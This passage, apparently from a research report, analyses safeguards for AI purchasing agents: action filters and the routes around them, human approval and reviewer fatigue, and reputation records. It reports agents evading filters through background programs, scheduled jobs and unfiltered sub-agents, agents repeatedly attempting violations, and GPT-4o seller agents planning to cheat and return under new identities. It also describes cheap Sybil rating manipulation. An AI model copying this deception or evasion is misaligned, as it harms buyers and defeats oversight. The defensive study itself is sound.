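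An agent's actions can bypass every filter outside the kernel in five ways, including through programs that keep running after the tool call ends and jobs that the agent schedules for later.

To test this, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 fixed actions through real products and compared each filter's log with an independent record from the kernel. Filters in the harness and at a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included starting a program and writing a file directly. A kernel filter checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. By these counts, all three together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

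The 15 actions used only four of the paths, and Toyoda and colleagues worked out the coverage of the other eleven on paper. They also counted an action as checked whenever it reached the filter, even if the filter made the wrong decision.

The purchasing firm can easily make the same comparison. If its bank statement shows a payment that is missing from the filter's log, the payment went around the filter. The firm can also keep the payment key in the filter instead of giving it to the agent, so that an agent that finds another route to the bank has no key to use there. FORGE can work this way, adding the credential to a web request as part of approving it. At PocketOS, by contrast, a working key was stored in a file where the agent could find it.

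### What the protection costs

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine several kinds of rule and keep the language model out of the final decision. When the agent proposes a call, a model fills in parts of a form with fixed choices, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted message. An ordinary program then compares the form with three layers of rules:

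- Task permissions allow only the tools that the user's request needs. An agent told to reorder paper can't open the payroll.
- Fixed prohibitions apply whatever the task is. One forbids sending anything out on the strength of planted instructions.
- Obligations demand a further step when something is uncertain, such as the user's approval if nobody can tell where an account number came from.

A language model drafts the rules beforehand from descriptions of the tools and examples of harmless tasks and successful attacks. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, then looks for any way of filling in the form that would satisfy the rules but break a stated safety condition. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final rules before they are used.

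The table shows ActGov's results on AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, alongside those of the other two filters. Each cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it.

| Filter and setting | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ActGov, rules drafted for similar tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| ActGov, rules drafted for a different test (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.6% → 0% | 76.7% → 10.0% |
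| FORGE, narrower rules about origin (Palumbo and colleagues) | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| LEANGUARD, agent allowed only to read (Sankar and colleagues) | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

All the filters stopped about 90% or more of attacks, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The ActGov figures are for an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-pro, which had a larger drop in completed tasks on AgentDyn than the three other models tested. One of those, Qwen3.6-flash, had no drop.

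Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the DeepSeek agent does 1,000 tasks and attackers target one of them. With ActGov, the agent finishes about 167 fewer tasks, and 0.08 successful attacks are prevented on average. A successful attack would have to do roughly 2,000 times as much damage as an unfinished task for ActGov to be worthwhile. If attackers target one task in ten, the ratio falls to about 20.

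The drop to 10 per cent came from using rules drafted for AgentDojo on AgentDyn's tasks. The rules didn't cover situations that came up in those tasks, and they blocked nearly everything. A firm whose agent starts buying a new kind of goods could have the same problem. The failure is at least easy to notice, because the work stops.

LEANGUARD scored low because Sankar and colleagues gave the agent permission to read records but not to change them, so it couldn't complete any task that required a change. In the telecom part of the test, where ordinary tasks needed no changes, the filter didn't reduce task success.

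A filter can even help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, where the main danger was that agents would break the company's rules. Average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. An agent that breaks the booking rules usually fails the task anyway, and a refusal that gives a reason lets it try again.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested whether such gains come only from giving the agent a second chance. On airline tasks, a filter combining written code with a model's judgement raised the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4.1 from 50 to 72 per cent in a single trial. Sending back every change once, without checking it, left the rate at 50 per cent. With another model, however, sending changes back unchecked helped as much as the filter. The filter also lets the next attempt through unchecked after two rejections, which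 may be reasonable for correcting honest mistakes but would protect a bank account poorly.

### False alarms

A filter's false alarm rate can vary widely with its settings. *Parallax* (2026) found that one filter blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at its strictest. Most of the 18 were blocked by a component trained to recognise planted instructions in text, which wrongly flagged ordinary emails and file changes.

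*StepGuard* (2026) analysed 307 false alarms from another filter. Harmless uses of sensitive tools caused 43.6 per cent of them, and suspicious material that the agent had handled safely caused 25.7 per cent. Purchasing would be prone to the first kind of false alarm, since every payment uses a sensitive tool.

False-alarm rates also depend on whether one counts calls or whole tasks. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent is per call, so if false alarms were independent, a task with 100 calls would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Often a false alarm leads only to a retry, because the agent finds another way. *TACT-Bench* (2026) shows how much this recovery matters. One filter interrupted 2.6 per cent of harmless tasks and never permanently refused an authorised call. Another interrupted 24.7 per cent and permanently refused an authorised call in 101 tasks (8.1 per cent of the total), 100 of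 which failed.

Correcting a filter's rules can greatly reduce false alarms. In *Think Before You Act*, a model wrote code to check airline bookings, and the code wrongly flagged 11.3 per cent of correct changes. After the model was shown some of the flagged calls and asked to correct any mistakes, the rate fell to 1.4 per cent.

### How filters fail

When a tool can do almost anything, a filter can't always judge its effects from the command. A filter can check the amount and account in a call to pay an invoice, but a call to run a program may show only the program's name. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a database update that, unknown to the user, also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode let it proceed. The paper's own filter first runs the command on an isolated copy and examines what changed. In this case, the trial run showed the database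 shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The filter's median decision time was 3.2 seconds. LEANGUARD instead refuses commands whose effects it can't model. Trial runs work well for files and databases, but a firm can't place a trial order with a real supplier to see whether the goods arrive.

A filter can also permit a series of actions that nobody would have permitted as a whole. If the firm's only limit is $10,000 an order, its agent can place six orders of that size with an untried supplier in one afternoon. Each approval in the filter's log will be correct, so a reviewer would have to add up the orders to notice the problem.

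In 22 of 60 runs in *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent working with a calendar disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each step was allowed. *SABER* (2026) found that sequences of individually plausible steps caused harm in 21 per cent of coding agents' runs, averaged across models. The monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) caught 86 per cent of violations that built up over several steps when it had a record of earlier steps, but only 20 per cent without it. The firm could apply the same idea by setting a weekly limit for each supplier.

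Toyoda and colleagues note that when an agent hands work to a second agent, the first agent's filter covers the second only if the two share a harness or the second inherits the filter's settings. Even an inherited filter can go wrong, because the first agent's instruction replaces the user's request, so anything the first agent decided on its own looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when one agent delegates to another, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back. If the review finds a problem, the filter only adds a warning to the results. A firm can detect an unfiltered second agent by looking for changes in its records that have no matching decision in the log. The firm can't filter its suppliers' agents, so it can only test how its own agent responds to them.

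Other bad actions break no rule. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect changes to airline bookings passed every question derived from the airline's policy, because the questions didn't cover what the customer had asked for. A purchasing agent that orders 40 desks instead of 40 chairs, from an approved supplier and within budget, would get through in the same way, and the firm would discover the mistake on delivery.

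Counting only the harm that gets through can make an agent look safer than it is. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a Llama 3.1 agent attempted violations at a rate of 82 per cent, but outside controls cut the rate of completed violations to 41 per cent. A firm should therefore track blocked calls as well as losses, because an agent that keeps attempting violations will do damage as soon as it finds a gap in the filter.

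A filter blocks fewer attacks when attackers adapt to it, so its block rate on a fixed set of attacks is best read as an upper limit.

### Why most held orders are good

Suppose the purchasing firm's filter catches 80 per cent of its 10 bad orders a year and holds 7 per cent of the 990 good ones. These rates are close to a result in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), where Meta's Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, flagged 85 per cent of violations and 9 per cent of harmless actions. (On AgentDojo's planted instructions, it caught only 54 per cent.) In a year the firm's filter would hold

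10 × 0.80 = 8 bad orders and 990 × 0.07 ≈ 69 good orders.

Of the 77 held orders, 8 are bad, or roughly one in ten. The filter is right about 80 per cent of bad orders and 93 per cent of good ones, yet most of its alarms are false, because good orders outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. In general, if a share *p* of orders is bad, the filter catches a share *r* of those and holds a share *f* of the good ones, then the share of held orders that are bad is

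*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula shows that halving the number of good orders held would help more than catching every bad one. If the filter caught all ten bad orders, about one held order in eight would be bad. If it instead held half as many good orders, the share would rise to nearly one in five. If only one order in 1,000 were bad, the share would fall to about one in ninety with the same filter.

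Stopping 8 bad orders saves the firm $64,000 a year, while the two that the filter misses still cost it $16,000. If the firm cancelled every held order, it would also lose 69 good ones, so the filter would save money only if each lost good order cost less than about $925. If someone examines each held order and always decides correctly, the firm can spend up to $831 on each examination without losing money.

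## Having a human check an action or a claim

The purchasing firm's filter holds 77 orders a year, and someone has to decide which go ahead. "Human verification" can mean three services. The principal can approve its own agent's action. An outside reviewer can check an action or a finished job for a fee. Or someone on site can confirm a fact that an agent can't observe, such as whether a supplier's warehouse contains any chairs.

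### Approval by the principal

When the filter holds a payment, the harness shows it to the principal, or to an employee with authority to approve it. That person allows or refuses it, and the filter releases or cancels the tool call and records the decision. An approval should cover only the exact call on the screen, so an agent that later changes the account number needs a new approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a looser option, in which a user of the company's coding agent can approve a whole type of action for the rest of a session. The user then gets fewer requests, but one hurried approval can cover actions that nobody has looked at.

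Approving an agent's actions takes the principal's time. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 approvals, or about eight seconds each. The agent may wait far longer, even all night, for someone to look at the screen.

A principal who approves a bad payment normally bears the loss. The approval may also weaken a claim against the provider, because the provider can reply that a person had the chance to stop the payment.

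### A paid outside reviewer

An outside reviewer is useful when the principal lacks the time or skill to judge a case. The firm sends the reviewer the order, the evidence and written criteria. The reviewer checks the evidence at its source, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, and returns a decision with reasons. A reviewer can also check a finished job, such as an agent's comparison of ten suppliers, before the firm relies on it.

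YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, paid people an average of $37 an hour to classify online job listings, which gives a rough idea of the price of a human check. At that rate, $10 per held order pays for about 16 minutes of a person's time. The nearest evidence on delay comes from open-source software, where volunteers and employees review code that agents have written. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' records to 13.5 hours in the second.

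Depending on the contract, a reviewer who carelessly passes a bad order may owe the firm compensation. But few people would accept liability for $8,000 in return for $10. Even a good reviewer who misses one in ten of the 8 bad orders the filter holds would cost the firm $6,400 a year. To compensate the firm for every miss, the reviewer would have to charge about $83 more per order.

### Confirming a fact in the world

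RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people directly. The agent posts a task, specifies the proof required, chooses a worker and puts the fee in escrow. The worker might, for example, go to an address and send back a photo. The marketplace releases the fee when the task is complete.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found 303 listings there on 20 February, with a median fee of $25 per worker. Twelve of these were for reconnaissance and verification, which they counted among the security risks, and paid a median of $10. At least 99 of the 303 came through channels built for programs, though people can use those channels too.

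The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks but showed little sign of finished work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling the job. One of the researchers did a small task and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

Agents could hire people, but few seem to have done so. By the end of May, YeckehZaare had found 779 genuine tasks, 404 of which the requesters had already cancelled. Only 72 tasks were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and such labels are unreliable. Two rival sites had one listing in total.

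Almost half of the 779 tasks required someone to act in the physical world. Requesters asked for photos in 37.1 per cent of tasks and proof of location in 10.7 per cent. A photo alone is weak evidence, since it may be old or show another building. The purchasing firm could ask for a photo that includes a code it sent that morning. It should also choose the worker itself rather than accept the supplier's recommendation, since the supplier may be dishonest. If the worker is wrong, the firm can withhold at most $25 through the escrow. To recover an $8,000 loss, it would have to find the worker and sue.

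### Choosing what a person should check

Irreversible actions most need a human check, because someone can correct a reversible one later. Costly actions come next, followed by those that are new to the agent, such as a first order from a supplier. Ambiguous requests also need a human check, since only the principal knows the intended meaning. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) similarly reserves human approval for actions that are high-risk or that the system has low confidence in.

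A rough test is whether a check saves more than it costs. If an order has a chance *p* of being bad, the reviewer rejects a share *q* of bad orders, and a bad order loses *L* dollars, a check is worth

*p* × *q* × *L*.

About one held order in ten is bad, so if a reviewer rejects nine bad orders in ten, each check is worth about $750. The other 923 orders include only 2 bad ones, so at the same rejection rate each check is worth about $16. At $10 a check, reviewing those 923 as well would lose money if the reviewer rejected less than 58 per cent of the bad orders, and a reviewer may become less alert when almost every order is fine.

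### What the reviewer needs to see

For a payment to new bank details, the reviewer should see the amount, the new account number, the account already on the supplier list, the original email and whether the bank can reverse the transfer. The agent's summary can't replace these, because any mistake the agent has made will probably be in the summary too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study participant used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

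Showing the exact command isn't enough if the user can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Better displays help people work faster but may not help them catch more mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the new screen helped participants find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but barely changed their accuracy (0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer with the new screen than with the old one (0.85). These effects are uncertain with so few participants, but the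 rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to test a new display before relying on it.

### How well people check

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. OpenAI's published rate of 99.1 per cent for its coding agent Codex is how often an automated reviewer, not a user, approves the actions it receives.

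A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If the purchasing firm's reviewer checked all 1,000 orders without making a mistake, they would still approve 99 per cent of them. To measure attention, someone has to plant bad actions and count how often people stop them.

In an Anthropic coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make automated review the default. The effect is still too large to dismiss, but Anthropic recommends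 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People also miss mistakes in finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers agent-written code that passed the visible tests but broke a stated requirement. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The 16 minutes of review that $10 buys may therefore be enough if the reviewer uses the time.

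Evidence from real projects is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. The agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their code reasonable. However, in Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 software practitioners, 33.6 per cent admitted becoming less careful with permission requests over time.

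People don't always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both members of the public and people at the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas someone answering a permission prompt usually starts from the agent's proposal. The purchasing firm could follow the study's order by having the reviewer look up the supplier's account number before seeing the agent's.

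The person checking an action should be able to refuse it as easily as approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

### Whether fewer prompts would help

The usual reply to these results is that people would check well if agents asked them less often and only about things that mattered. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues this using a simulation in which the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When a filter sent only 64 per cent of actions for review, 42 per cent got through. An attacker could exploit such fatigue by burying one malicious action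 among dozens of harmless ones. But the simulation's results follow from Turan's assumption about how people tire, and two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in normal work.

Yan tested the idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

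| Who decided what to ask about | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the agent asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed on the doubtful actions | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user, through rules set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model chose ten prompts that covered all seven unrequested actions, yet people blocked no more of them. Users who wrote their own rules did worse, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, so they can't show what happens after hundreds of prompts.

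Anthropic's longer sessions suggest that people tire. But even early on, testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, so avoiding fatigue would have raised the overall catch rate only to that level. People blocked far more in Yan's experiment, perhaps because the prompts were in plain language and bad actions were common. When bad actions are rare, someone who has approved forty harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

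The type of question people are asked may matter more than the number of questions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of single actions, although a plan may give them more to disagree with. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations during a task with one at the end. The 48 participants preferred confirming during the task, according to Salerno and colleagues, but that doesn't show that they caught more errors.

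Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. Every programmer received the feedback, so practice could account for some of the rise. The alertness that follows a visible failure may also fade quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between.

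### Reviewing the 77 held orders

The firm pays $10 for each of the 77 reviews, or $770 a year. Eight of the reviewed orders are bad. The table shows what the firm gets for that money if reviewers reject nine in ten of the bad orders, and what it gets if they do only as well as the people in the experiments. In both cases, we assume that they approve every good order.

| Share of held bad orders rejected | Bad orders that go through | Yearly loss | Gain after paying for review |
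|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | $22,400 | $56,830 |
| 59.6% (Yan, every action) | 5.2 | $41,900 | $37,400 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | 8.9 | $71,300 | $7,900 |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 prompts) | 9.6 | $76,800 | $2,400 |

Even the reviewer who approves almost everything covers the fee, because rejecting one bad order saves $8,000. But the firm may budget for a loss of $22,400, loosen its other safeguards and then lose over $70,000. Wrong refusals would also reduce the gain. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action separately refused about 6 per cent of the actions the task required. At that rate, the firm would lose about four of the 69 good orders held for review.

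Raising the share of bad orders rejected from 13.6 to 90 per cent would save about $48,900 a year, or $635 for each held order. The firm can therefore afford to phone every supplier on the list and make site visits to some. Its reviewer sees only about three held orders a fortnight, so fatigue shouldn't be a serious problem. But only 8 held orders a year are bad, so the firm would need years to learn how many of them the reviewer misses. It could find out sooner by adding a few fake bad orders to the queue, blocking their payment in advance, and telling the reviewer afterwards which ones were wrongly approved.

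## Keeping reputation records that can be relied on

So far the purchasing firm has judged each order without considering how the supplier behaved on earlier ones. With a reputation record, the firm's reviewer could concentrate on suppliers with poor histories. Suppliers might also behave better if they had a good history to lose, though this is less certain when software makes their decisions.

### What reputation achieves among people

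A good reputation online is worth money. For *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established seller of vintage postcards offer matched lots under its usual name and under new names. Buyers paid 8.1 per cent more under the usual name. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* that an eBay seller's sales grew by 5 per cent a week before its first bad rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week afterwards. Luca estimated in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2016) that an extra star on Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent.

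If an established name were worth 8.1 per cent to the firm's suppliers too, it would bring them an extra $810 on a $10,000 order. A supplier that keeps the money and ships nothing gains $8,000, about as much as the premium on ten orders. A supplier that plans to leave the market before filling ten more orders, or to return under a new name, has little reason to protect the old one. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 44 per cent rise in negative feedback before eBay sellers leave. Some of those sellers may have been failing rather than cheating, but their buyers still lost out.

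A good record can make cheating more tempting. In the economic model of *Tempting the Agent*, an agent with a better record gets larger jobs, so it has more to lose by cheating but can also take more at once.

### Whether ratings change what agents do

Lei and colleagues built a simulated market in which GPT-4o agents were both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers could earn $4 on a good product or $6 by passing off a poor one as good, and buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or down. With only ratings to discourage cheating, 46 of 357 sales were counterfeit on average. When asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to exploit the end of the game, and 63 per cent said they planned to come back under a new identity.

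The questions may have suggested some of these plans. The amount of cheating also varied widely. Counterfeit sales averaged only 7 to 10 in versions where sellers could message one another and faced financial pressure. The simulation shows that ratings alone don't reliably stop such agents from cheating, but it doesn't show how much cheating to expect in a real marketplace.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied agents that write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the agents invented product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, even when instructed to be honest. A rating penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. But the agents invented less only when they were also reminded, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. Explaining the rating rule in advance didn't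 produce the same self-correction. Reputation also had only a weak effect on language models in the CoopEval cooperation games. A marketplace should therefore rely on reputation records mainly to steer buyers away from bad sellers.

### What to rate, and whose word to take

Whoever runs a reputation record must first decide what it measures. "Did the goods arrive by the agreed date?" is a better question than "How was this supplier?" because two honest buyers will usually answer it the same way. Each question also needs a fixed scale. An agent can be reliable at one kind of work and poor at another, so *TrustFlow* (2026) replaces the single score with separate scores for different topics.

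The next decision is who may submit ratings. The safest rule allows one rating per completed deal, and only from the buyer or seller in that deal. The marketplace can enforce this by matching each rating to a payment and an order number that both sides have signed. The buying firm could also attach the delivery record, so that others needn't rely on its opinion.

Even real customers complain by mistake. If every complaint lowers a seller's rating, a penalty harsh enough to deter liars will also hurt honest sellers. Yang and colleagues use this penalty instead:

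*c* × (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of customers who complain, *τ* is the share allowed without penalty, *r* is the seller's current rating from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty. The *λ* factor increases the penalty for highly rated sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain about fewer of their lies. At the paper's *λ* of about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a zero rating for the same excess complaints.

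In simulations with four language models, this penalty protected buyers better than the alternatives tested, without any loss to honest sellers. But the forgiven share has to suit the market. The paper's value is about 7.5 per cent, whereas only 1 per cent of the purchasing firm's orders go wrong. If the firm used the paper's value, a supplier could cheat on one order in twenty and keep a perfect rating.

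### Turning ratings into a score

A simple average doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A supplier whose only deal went well scores 100 per cent, higher than a supplier with 95 good deals and 5 bad ones, though most buyers would trust the second more.

A Bayesian score starts from an assumption about newcomers and adjusts it as evidence comes in. The version in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, amounts to

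(good deals + 1) / (all deals + 2).

A newcomer scores 0.50. One good deal raises the score to 2/3, or 0.67, while 95 good deals out of 100 give 96/102, or 0.94, so the agent with the longer record now ranks higher, as it should.

A third method gives more weight to raters with better standing. Suppose a rater with a standing of 0.9 gives a supplier 40 out of 100, and two raters with a standing of 0.1 give it 100. The simple average is 80. Weighting each rating by the rater's standing gives

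(0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 100) / 1.1 ≈ 51.

The marketplace then has to work out each rater's standing. *TrustFlow* derives it from the rater's own dealings and passes reputation from agent to agent, much as Google's PageRank passes importance along links between web pages.

Old ratings should also count for less. If the marketplace multiplies both counts in the Bayesian formula by 0.9 before adding each new deal, a supplier with 95 good deals followed by 5 bad ones scores 0.58 instead of 0.94. But a supplier can then offset one large theft with a run of small honest orders, unless the marketplace also weights each deal by its value.

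Changing an agent's model raises a similar problem. Deleting the old ratings would punish providers for every improvement, but keeping them would give the new model a reputation it hasn't earned. A compromise is to keep the agent's name but count earlier deals at, say, a tenth of their weight. The supplier with 95 good deals out of 100 would then fall from 0.94 to 0.88 and could recover within a few dozen deals. This works only if providers declare their updates, which the drop in score discourages.

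### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest public test of agent reputation so far uses the ERC-8004 standard and operates without most of these rules. The standard now has registries on several blockchains (shared public ledgers). Each agent gets an identity token that links to a file describing the agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operators can post a rating. The ratings stay with the token even if the owner edits the file or sells the token. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, but these weren't yet running.

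In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
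| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Over half of those on Ethereum had no file, and 49,187 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, used the same stock description of a trading agent. A listed service also may not work. According to ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a commercial tracker, only 279 of 2,088 computers hosting agents responded successfully when contacted on 30 November.

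Even honest ratings were hard to interpret, because reviewers could enter any number and give it any label. The same field held scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, half of the ratings labelled "review" were 4 or below and a quarter were 86 or above, so their average is meaningless.

### How sure the Sybil flags are

A new blockchain account usually has to receive money before it can pay for a transaction, so Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer. If two reviewers' money came from the same source, directly or through a chain of other accounts, they flagged both reviewers. They ignored sources that were smart contracts, and they linked groups on different blockchains that shared an address.

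Two reviewers with the same source of money may still be different people. This method could link customers who withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange, or staff at the same company. Xiong and colleagues describe the groups as possibly coordinated and did not try to identify the owners, so nobody knows how many flags are wrong.

Some groups of accounts, however, behave in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked accounts wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of that blockchain's total. Most of these ratings were exactly 70 out of 100.

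Some flagged ratings may come from automated testing rather than fraud. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. If every flagged reviewer had been paid to praise agents, removing their ratings should have lowered scores on both chains.

Even without the flags, there is a case against relying on these ratings. At least 98.7 per cent of ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents typically use. More recently, ASPERN counted 911,582 ratings by about the end of November. Ten accounts had written 34 per cent of them, and 92 per cent of rated agents had only one rater.

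### A good score for 24 cents

Suppose a supplier's agent has ten ratings that average 20 out of 100. Posting a rating on Base costs a median of $0.0027. The supplier opens some new accounts and posts 90 perfect ratings, which brings its average to

(10 × 20 + 90 × 100) / 100 = 92

for 90 × $0.0027, or about 24 cents. Since the registry accepts numbers far above 100, a single rating of 812 would have the same effect for about a quarter of a cent. An attacker can ruin a rival just as cheaply. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

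Xiong and colleagues recommend rejecting numbers outside a fixed range and using the median (the middle rating), so that one extreme value can't move the score. That would stop the single-rating attacks. But the supplier with ten poor ratings needs only eleven perfect ones to raise its median to 100, at a cost of 3 cents. A Bayesian score doesn't help much. If the ten ratings represent two good deals and eight bad ones, 90 invented good deals raise the score from 0.25 to 0.91.

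Few people have much at stake in these ratings yet. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is still 259 times the cost of a rating, and the attack would be far more profitable if a firm used the ratings to choose suppliers for $10,000 orders.

### Making ratings depend on real payments

One remedy is to accept ratings only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has a field for proof of payment, but it is optional and the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings included such a proof, and flagged reviewers had written 92.6 per cent of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence.

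At least 668 of those proofs match a real payment, but the money went into one shared escrow account, so the payment doesn't show which agent earned it. Flagged reviewers may have paid their own agents or copied other people's receipts, or some of the flags may be wrong. To tell these possibilities apart, a registry would need each payment to include the identity of the agent it was for.

Even a verified payment can be a sham, since a supplier can buy from itself and get back everything except the marketplace's fee. If the marketplace took 1 per cent of each $10,000 order, 90 fake orders would cost the supplier $9,000 instead of 24 cents, which is more than the $8,000 it could gain from one theft. But if the marketplace gave small orders the same weight as large ones, 90 fake orders of $10 would cost only $9. The marketplace therefore needs to weight ratings in proportion to the money spent.

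This protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. They have to find customers willing to buy from an unrated supplier, and the ratings from their first small orders barely count beside those of an established competitor. Xiong and colleagues also suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers whose money comes from the same source. This would make it harder to profit from extra accounts, but it would also reduce the influence of unrelated reviewers who use the same exchange. The researchers didn't test these changes.

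### Weighting raters within a team

*DRF*, short for dynamic reputation filtering (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tests a system that gives more weight to grades from agents with better reputations, although its agents all work for one principal. A coordinating agent picks several agents for each task, and each solves it and grades the others' solutions. An agent gains reputation if its weighted grade reaches a set threshold and loses some if it doesn't. The coordinator then favours agents with good reputations and low costs, while sometimes trying those it has seldom used.

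All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, with instructions that made 30 per cent of them weak or malicious, 30 per cent strong and the rest average. DRF did better than the other methods on both kinds of task, and its advantage over the next best, DyLAN, was larger with 18 agents than with 6.

| Task and number of agents to choose from | DRF | DyLAN | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 6 agents | 84.3% | 80.2% | 74.2% |
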